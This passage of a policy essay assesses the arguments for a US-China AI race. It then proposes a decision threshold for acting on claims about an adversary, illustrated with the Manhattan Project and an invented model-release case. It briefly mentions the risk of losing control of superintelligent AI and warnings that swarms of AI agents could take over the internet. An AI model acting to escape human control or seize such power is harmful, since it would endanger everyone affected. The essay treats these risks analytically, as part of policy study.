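Chinese policy documents mostly describe the use of AI throughout the economy. In its 2017 AI plan, the government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 set adoption targets, such as a rate above 70 percent for AI devices and agents by 2027. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks China is running several races at once: to make models cheaper, get people to adopt them, and build AI into robots,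 cars and factories.

This is close to the race in the Action Plan, where the largest ecosystem wins. A country could lose that race even if its best model never fell behind. Chan names electricity supply, open-weight models and computing power for university research as American weaknesses in that race, and training frontier models faster would not fix any of them.

There is evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, China's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI. The word can mean "general", as in AGI, or "general-purpose", so the statement supports both readings. Some company leaders have been clearer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, as exceptions to the rule that people in China discuss AGI less than Americans do. In September 2025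 Wu said that Alibaba's ultimate goal was superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. American Affairs also reports that opinion in China is divided, and that some researchers, especially at start-ups that develop models, share the American view of AGI as a decisive threshold.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from fewer rules, and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The American government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile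 with a belief that America is in a race it must win.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reason to give little weight to how often Americans repeat the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Evidence for or against it has to come from China. Public documents are weak evidence against a secret programme, since the government would not announce one. A very large training programme, however, would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it needs many scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

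The dispute matters less than it seems for predicting what China will build. Chan notes that Chinese laboratories are working on coding and long autonomous tasks, which American companies also treat as the way to more powerful AI. A laboratory that keeps improving its models at those tasks may build much the same system whether or not its government wanted AGI. So the public record supports the claim that some Chinese companies are aiming for the same thing as American ones, but not the claim that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world.

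The state's goals still affect how it would respond to an offer to limit the most powerful models. A government that mainly wants better factories would give up less by agreeing than one that expects those models to determine who rules the world.

### Whether China would hold back

Nobody has tested whether China would slow down if the United States did, because the United States has not slowed down. The available evidence concerns smaller acts of restraint.

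The Chinese government has often been willing to delay its own companies. Since 2023 it has required them to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Officials use these assessments largely to control political content, which shows that Beijing will accept delays when it sees a threat to its power. A system that might escape human control could be such a threat. According to Castillo and Chan, the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI's security risks.

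China has also made some international commitments. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government announced any limit on what its companies may build.

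DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Such promises are easy to make. Moonshot gave up something more tangible when it excluded hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese company was willing to make its product worse at one task for the sake of safety, even while competing with American firms. But the precaution achieved little, and weakening one skill somewhat is very different from slowing the training of the next model.

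Other evidence suggests little restraint. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models. The firm's chief analyst said that DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails". Chan cites American government tests in which the safeguards on Chinese models were easier to bypass than those on American models. Weak safeguards may come from indifference, lack of money or lack of skill, but only indifference would suggest that China would refuse an agreement.

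Some commentators have nonetheless confidently predicted how China would respond to an offer that nobody had made. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called the belief that China would not slow down "complete BS". In January, Amodei was almost as confident that China would not slow down.

The premise also covers two different situations. If the United States slowed down without asking for anything in return, China would have little reason to follow, except that it would have less American work to copy. If the United States offered a verifiable limit on both countries, China would have to choose between accepting it and racing a rival with far more computing power. Evidence that China would not follow a unilateral slowdown does not show that it would reject a mutual limit.

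### Whether being first is decisive

A lead is decisive if the leader can use it to stop others from ever catching up or resisting. The best-known argument that a lead in AI would be decisive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who urged the United States in 2024 to compete hard and stay ahead. People who share this view suggest that superintelligent AI might leave a rival unable to deter an attack, by finding the rival's nuclear submarines or designing an impenetrable missile defence.

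Researchers have since argued both sides. In a 2025 RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argued that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the same collection that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that spies could soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win such a race, and it might not be the United States.

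*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the premise used to justify racing also weakens the case for it. If being first would give one country control over all the others, its rivals have a strong reason to sabotage or attack its AI programme before it succeeds. If it would not, there is much less reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is unlikely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

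The premise that the race is decisive is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China is close. If China can match any American model within about six months, the United States has to make its advantage permanent in that time. The usual explanation is that AI would start speeding up its own development. If research went ten times as fast once a model passed some threshold, a six-month lead would equal 60 months of progress at the old pace. But China would speed up too when it reached the same threshold, unless the United States had already found a way to stop it. Anyone who calls the race decisive therefore needs to explain what the United States would do during those six months, and few of them do.

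A lead may also fail to protect a country from weaker models. The groups that TeamT5 watched did damage with models behind the American frontier. Being first would not have prevented those attacks, though better defences might have. There is too little evidence to rule out a decisive lead, and the stakes are too high to ignore the possibility, but no one has yet shown how a lead of a few months would become decisive.

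### Whether hurrying adds danger

The Pentagon concedes in its instruction to staff that speed carries some risk. The disagreement is about how much risk, and whether losing the race would be worse.

Rendall and colleagues think the greatest danger is that people lose control of an AI system much smarter than they are. They argue that a race leaves less time for safety research, takes money and people away from it, and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept more than a 10% chance of losing control.

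Aschenbrenner used the same danger as a reason to race. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to make its systems safe, while one neck and neck with a rival could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that he never explains how the United States would get China to accept its terms, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it has shown little concern about whether such systems would be safe. This last objection is the most damaging, because a lead adds to safety only if the leader slows down at some stage. People who use this argument should therefore say in advance when that would be, and anyone who opposes slowing down under any conditions cannot use it.

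The choice between racing and slowing down depends partly on how good or bad a Chinese success would be, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that racing raises the chance that the United States wins the race from 60 to 80 percent, but also raises the chance that the winner loses control from 10 to 25 percent. Success means winning and keeping control. An American success is worth 100 points and loss of control is worth zero. Racing then has the higher expected score if a Chinese success is worth less than about 29 points, and slowing down does if it is worth more. At 10 points, racing scores about 62 and slowing down about 58, while at 50 points racing scores about 68 and slowing down 72.

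People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about racing, because they can differ on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with a catastrophe for everyone. This is also why advocates of racing spend so much time describing Chinese authoritarianism. Chinese authoritarianism is relevant, but it doesn't show how much danger speed adds, so an assessor should ask for that number separately.

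### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. He warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours. By the end of the day the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

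ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the plan's three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, including offices and laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, these governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still.

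The main American objection was that China would gain. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, and Speaker Johnson ruled out a moratorium for the same reason. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, advised developers to "run as fast as you can". This objection applies mainly to the speed limit and hardly at all to the first part of the plan, since on-site evaluators would delay training very little.

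Amodei replied that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Whether that is true depends on the sizes of the lead and the slowdown. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries have been improving at the same rate, and only the United States slows down. If it continues at 80 percent of its old speed, China needs 30 months to catch up. At half speed, China needs 12 months. If a third of China's progress comes from copying the United States, and that third slows in proportion to American progress, the 12 months become 18.

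Amodei also wanted to widen the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The September plan is less of a reversal than it looks. In his January essay, he thought a general slowdown was untenable, but he already hoped that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies some time to build AI more carefully.

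China objected most to the chip controls. Its commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", and its foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and confrontation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admits slowing AI will require China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen the American lead. That is a fair description of the plan. The controls give the United States time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to refuse a limit on the pace of AI development, which would hold it in second place.

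American opponents feared that the plan would help China catch up, and Chinese state media said it would keep China behind. The opponents were talking about the pacing, which would narrow the gap, and state media about the controls, which would widen it. Nobody has published a good estimate of which effect is larger.

Critics in both countries also questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back their competitors. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made the same charge, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had signed contracts for computing power, including $35 billion with one supplier and $45 billion with another. These purchases are weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down but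 refused to do so alone would also keep buying computing power until the others agreed. A better test is whether the company accepts a limit that costs it money when its competitors accept the same one.

Some forms of cooperation do not require either side to slow down. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Methods for keeping AI under control are similar, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its systems. The Center for American Progress (2026) urged both governments to discuss this risk at their dialogue, despite their rivalry and distrust. Some safety methods might also make a rival's models more useful, so officials would have to choose what to share.

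### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month, and Moonshot had Kimi K3 ready in July. This might look like a small experiment in what happens when America holds back, and people who oppose any slowdown can cite the releases as proof that China fills every gap.

The timing proves very little. Developers need months to train and test a large model, so both companies must have begun well before the order. Chinese companies also release models so often that one was likely to appear whatever Washington did. If they together release a notable model every six weeks on average, at irregular intervals, the chance of at least one release in the month after any given date is about 50%.

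The order also restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not limit the training of new ones. It was therefore not a slowdown in the sense Amodei proposed, and China's reaction gives almost no evidence of whether China would accept one.

The episode is better evidence about how close China was. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both trailed the leading American models in government tests of hacking skill, so foreign users who lost Fable 5 could not get its equal from China that summer, at least for hacking. They could get a model that was a few months behind and often cheaper. That may have been enough for many ordinary jobs.

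That could hurt the United States in the race for customers. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare foreign customers' use of American and Chinese models before and after the order, and check whether those who left came back. They could also look for an effect on copying. If Chinese laboratories depended heavily on access to the newest American models, a long suspension should have slowed their later releases. A short one would probably have no detectable effect, because the laboratories could keep using outputs they had already collected.

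### The premises compared

The verdicts below are as of December 2026. The argument for never slowing down needs all five premises, and the last two have the least support.

| Premise | Verdict | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is close enough to overtake | Close, but not about to lead | Lags of two to seven months in tests of open-weight models | Far less computing power; some progress depends on copying | A Chinese model that leads in independent tests, or large-scale production of advanced chips in China |
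| China is aiming for the same thing | True of some companies, unproven for the state | DeepSeek's and Alibaba's stated goals | Policy documents about adoption and industry | A state programme that concentrates chips on one very large training effort |
| China would not slow down if the United States did | Untested | Weak safeguards; hostile replies to the September plan | Controls on its own companies; Moonshot's removal of hacking data; the agreement to hold talks | China's answer to a specific offer that binds both sides and that each can check |
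| Being first is decisive | Possible, but nobody has shown how | AI might speed up its own development | Short lags, spying and nuclear deterrence | A lead that keeps growing after AI takes over most AI research |
| Hurrying does not add more danger than it is worth | Poorly supported | A lead could buy time for safety work | Less time for safety research; few racers say when they would slow down | Reliable methods of control, or a binding promise to spend the lead on safety |

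## Setting a standard of proof and a date for review

An untested or poorly supported premise may still be true, and people have to decide before anyone can be sure. How probable a claim about an adversary's capability must be before they act on it depends on how much harm would come from acting if the claim is false and from not acting if it is true. The standard below is a proposal that no government or company uses. It combines a rule from medicine with precautions that might have caught errors such as the missile gap.

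### The threshold

Suppose that acting on a claim, compared with not acting, gains *G* if the claim is true and loses *L* if it is false. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, the expected gain is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Acting is worthwhile only if the gain is larger, which means that

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If a mistake would do three times as much harm as success would do good (*L* = 3 and *G* = 1), the claim must be more than 75 percent likely to be true. If success would prevent a catastrophe (*L* = 3 and *G* = 30), just over 9 percent is enough.

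Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, proposed this kind of rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the same formula for the threshold, 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. They say doctors have not used it widely, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

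The probability and the gain must refer to the same event. Suppose a defence would prevent 100 points of damage in an attack, and a rival that has the weapon has a 10 percent chance of using it. *G* is then 10 for the claim that the rival has the weapon and 100 for the claim that it will attack. Someone who combines the probability that the rival has the weapon with a gain of 100 exaggerates the benefit tenfold.

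If acting does more harm than good even when the claim is true, no probability that it is true is high enough to justify acting. The assessor can then stop investigating the adversary, because the findings would not change the decision. The formula also fails for self-fulfilling claims, because it assumes that acting does not change the probability that the claim is true.

### Irreversible steps, further inquiry and deadlines

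Irreversible steps need stronger evidence because the harm from a mistake lasts longer. Suppose wrongly relaxing a safeguard does half a point of harm a month, and rightly relaxing it brings one point of benefit. If the company can restore the safeguard after two months, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. If it has published a file that nobody can recall, and the harm continues for 18 months, *L* is 9 and the threshold is 90 percent. Failing to act can also do permanent damage, and preventing that damage counts towards *G*.

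The bar for acting immediately is also higher when little would be lost by inquiring further. Pauker and Kassirer set two thresholds for cases in which a doctor can order a test. The doctor treats immediately above the higher one, does nothing below the lower one, and tests in between. Suppose an inquiry would settle whether an adversary claim is true, but the delay would lose a share *d* of the gain. Acting immediately is better than inquiring first only if *p* is above *L*/(*L* + *dG*). With *L* = 3 and *G* = 1, the bar is 97 percent if the delay would lose a tenth of the gain, and 86 percent if it would lose half.

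If the delay would lose the whole gain, the required probability falls to 75 percent, the same as if no inquiry were possible. Limited time to act can therefore excuse someone from checking first, but it can't justify acting on a claim that is only 60 percent likely when a mistake would do three times as much harm as success would do good.

### What a claimant should supply

The person who wants to act should have to make the case, because they usually know the evidence best and often gain from the decision. The case should include at least eight items.

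| Item | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| A checkable claim | The adversary, task, level of possession, success rate and cost, and an observation that would prove the claim false |
| Evidence, ranked by kind | Observed use and independent tests first, boasts and inference last; repeats of one report count once |
| A date | When the adversary will have the capability, and when the claim expires |
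| An estimate of added harm | Who else would gain the capability, and what they would do with it |
| A check for self-fulfilment | The adversary's chances if we act and if we hold back |
| The alternatives considered | What each would achieve, including partial steps |
| A named dissenter | The best case against the claim, signed and unedited |
| An outside reviewer | Somebody who neither gains from the decision nor works for those who do |

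If any item on the list is missing, the decision-maker should treat the argument as unproven and decide on other grounds. A page may be enough for a small step that is easy to undo. Parts of the list are already in use. The American test of foreign availability requires several kinds of evidence, and Anthropic's policy requires its board and its trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk.

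A dissent is useful even when it is wrong, because it shows readers which step of the argument is in dispute. The Army and the Air Force dissented from the August 1960 missile estimate in opposite directions, so readers still had to examine the reasons.

### Reviewing secret evidence

Claimants often say they can't show their evidence because it is secret. Courts have partly solved this problem. In Britain, lawyers with security clearance, called special advocates, can challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. American judges can let prosecutors replace classified documents with unclassified summaries. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is weaker because all the officials who review a secret flaw work for the government that may want to use it.

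An outside reviewer with security clearance could publish what kinds of evidence support a claim about an adversary, how many independent sources there are, how likely the search was to miss a real programme, and whether any agency disagrees. In late 1960 such a reviewer could have told senators that official forecasts of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 ranged from 50 to 200, without mentioning the U-2. Sometimes even the number of sources would reveal too much, and the reviewer would have to say less. If the claimant doesn't let anyone independent see the evidence, outsiders have only the claimant's word to go on.

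### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when American scientists first acted on it. According to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following April Germany had a uranium research programme and had banned uranium exports. Its armies then captured a large stock of uranium in Belgium and the world's largest heavy water plant in Norway. In October 1940 German reactor experiments were still comparable to American ones. *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 1990) argues that the German research was a weapons programme.

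Suppose that having a bomb would have spared the Allies 100 units of harm if Germany got one, and that a needless programme would have done 5 units of harm. A programme would then have been justified if the chance of a German bomb was above about 5 percent, and nobody in 1942 had good reason to put the chance that low.

By then Germany had fallen behind. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe made an error that led the Germans to rule out graphite for their reactors. Leo Szilard had recently persuaded American scientists to keep their results secret, so the Germans could not find the mistake by reading American journals. Withholding research seems to have slowed Germany, though the missing papers also alerted Georgy Flerov in the Soviet Union.

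The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing Allied armies, discovered how far behind Germany was. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes its breakthrough at Strasbourg in late November 1944. The mission's commander, Boris Pash, found several German physicists disguised as medical staff at a hospital. They refused to talk, but their letters and papers showed that Germany had not separated a useful amount of bomb-grade uranium and had only recently started work on a reactor. The mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

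Senior officials believed this enough to act on it. Eisenhower's chief of staff asked Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, whether the army should speed up its attack and accept heavier casualties to forestall a German bomb. Bush said there was no need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was more guarded. He wrote in March 1945 that the evidence tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. According to the Department of Energy, the last fears ended in April, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

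If the Strasbourg papers lowered the estimated chance of a German bomb to 1 percent, the estimate was now well below the 5 percent threshold. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. It had already spent much of the money, so finishing was cheaper than starting had been. But the arms race that the physicist Niels Bohr was warning about had not yet begun, so it could still be avoided.

The Alsos mission also outlived its original purpose. In September 1944 Groves's aide Robert Furman had written that he would close down its atomic work once it was clear that Germany had made no progress. Instead, the mission got more staff and its own equipment early in 1945. Houghton argues that its main aim became keeping German scientists and uranium out of Soviet hands. This new aim may have been a good reason to continue.

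### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

*Rotblat Account* explains that Joseph Rotblat joined the project to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

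Rotblat writes that colleagues most often gave curiosity as their reason for staying. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He was recalling, about forty years later, people he disagreed with, but Richard Feynman's account is similar. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Feynman admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

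Secrecy also kept the question from spreading. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reason for leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, the physicist Robert Wilson recalls that scientists at Los Alamos understood only at the end of the war that the Germans had made no real progress toward a bomb, so some who stayed may not have known what Rotblat knew.

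Early in 1945 Wilson called a meeting to ask why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble, then came and dominated the discussion. The twenty or so people there agreed that the world should see the bomb before countries met to organise the United Nations, so that they would not plan the peace in ignorance of it. This was the nearest thing to a review that Wilson describes, but the group had no power to stop the work, and Oppenheimer, who did most to answer its question, was in charge of that work.

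The best reply to Rotblat is that the war with Japan was a new reason to continue the project. Heavy fighting continued, and the Allies planned to invade Japan in November 1945. Byers reports that as early as May 1943, officials had discussed using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese seemed less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Yet according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves later said that in December 1944 Roosevelt had been willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary.

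Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue the work, but it did not depend on an adversary having the bomb. Japan's atomic research had made little progress. Evidence about Germany could not support this argument, which needed its own comparison of alternatives. In March 1945 Groves and the under-secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. In the same conversation, Groves said that flinching from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

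On 11 June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A scientific panel advising the government rejected the idea within a week. A review in December 1944 might also have approved using the bomb against Japan, but the government would have had eight months, rather than eight weeks, to examine the alternatives.

*The Race for the Bomb* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes the project's shift from Germany to Japan as gradual. There was no obvious day to stop and reconsider, so the people who approve an adversary claim should set a review date in advance. Three months is a sensible limit for AI models, where lags are a few months, while a year may be suitable for a nuclear programme that needs large plants. They should also list events that would bring the review forward, such as the capture of an enemy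 laboratory. The argument should lapse on the review date unless somebody renews it with current evidence, and a new reason should need a new approval.

### A worked case

In this invented case, a firm wants to publish the weights of an AI model that is good at hacking. The firm argues that this would add no harm because a rival's open-weight model, R, already exists.

The firm first restates its claim: as of 1 June, a person with no security training can use R to build a working attack on common business software within a week, for under $2,000, in at least three attempts out of ten. A supervised trial with beginners could disprove this.

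The firm starts by giving the claim a 40 percent probability of being true. R's developer has announced a high test score, which would be 90 percent likely if the claim were true and 60 percent likely if it were false. This evidence raises the probability to 50 percent. An outside laboratory then gives R to 20 beginners on an isolated network, and seven succeed. A result at least that good would be 60 percent likely if the claim were true and 12 percent likely if it were false, so the probability rises to 83 percent.

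Next, the firm estimates the added harm over a year. About 1,000 would-be attackers could use its model. If the claim is true, 900 of them can already use R, and if it is false, only 200 can. Each attacker who can't already use R would do $50,000 of damage on average with the firm's model. Each attacker who can would do an extra $10,000, because the firm's model is slightly better than R. The added damage is $14 million if the claim is true and $42 million if it is false.

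The release can't make the claim true, because R is already public. But R's developer could use the firm's model to build a stronger successor, so the firm adds $1 million of harm in both cases. It expects defenders to gain $20 million from the release. The table shows the net result of each option, including limited access, which the firm did not consider at first.

| Option | Claim true | Claim false |
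|---|---|---|
| Publish the model | $5 million gain | $23 million loss |
| Give access only to vetted defenders | $14 million gain | $14 million gain |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

Publishing has a *G* of 5 and an *L* of 23 compared with doing neither, so the threshold is 82 percent. The claim passes by one percentage point. The named dissenter objects that each newcomer might do $60,000 of damage, which would raise the threshold to 89 percent. A larger trial would take only a few weeks, so the threshold for publishing immediately is even higher.

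The outside reviewer finds a bigger problem, which is that the firm has compared publishing only with doing nothing. The firm could instead let vetted defenders use the model on its own computers, which would bring $15 million of benefit and $1 million of harm whether or not the claim is true. Publishing is $9 million worse than this even if the claim is true, so no probability that the claim is true would justify publishing. The firm gives vetted defenders access and sets a review for 1 September.

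By then the rival has published a better model, R2, and in a new trial beginners do better with R2 than with the firm's model. The new claim is that attackers can already get from R2 nearly everything the firm's model would give them. If the claim is true, publishing would add only $2 million of harm, for a net gain of $18 million, $4 million better than limited access. If it is false, publishing would still lose $23 million, $37 million worse than limited access. The threshold for publishing is now a 90 percent probability that the claim is true. The reviewer puts the probability at 95 percent and knows of no cheap test that would change it much, so the firm may publish.

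### Objections

Critics who call such numbers falsely precise are partly right, since nobody knows the average damage per newcomer to within a fifth, and changing it by a fifth reversed the first result in the worked case. The calculation still showed which figure the decision depended on. When the inputs are uncertain, the assessor should give a range. If a mistake might cost anywhere from 3 to 30 times what success would gain, the threshold lies between 75 and 97 percent. A claim at 60 percent fails throughout that range, and one at 99 percent passes. The rule gives no answer for a claim at 85 percent, and the decision-maker should say openly that the choice is a matter of judgement. Fixing the gains and losses before looking at the evidence also makes it harder to adjust them to suit a conclusion.

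Another objection is that adversaries will not wait for a review. This is true, and the formula accounts for it by including the losses from delay. Review can also take place alongside the work. According to Groves's memorandum, committees of scientists examined the prospects for an atomic bomb in the early years, and the work intensified as a result. In an emergency, officials can approve a reversible step and let the approval expire within days. When the only useful step is both immediate and irreversible, the standard offers only the basic threshold, and some decisions will be wrong.

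The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers can be captured. Oppenheimer chaired the panel that rejected the Franck committee's proposal while he was directing the laboratory building the bomb. Outsiders can be biased too. In 1976 the CIA let a group called Team B re-examine the secret evidence on Soviet forces, and the organisers chose members who already took a darker view of Soviet aims. Team B predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

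One remedy is to let parties with opposing interests each appoint a reviewer and publish both opinions. Another is to publish reviewers' past forecasts alongside the outcomes, so that the next decision-maker can choose people who have been right. A leader who wants a particular answer could still ignore the review, but others could use the published record to challenge the decision at the next review date.
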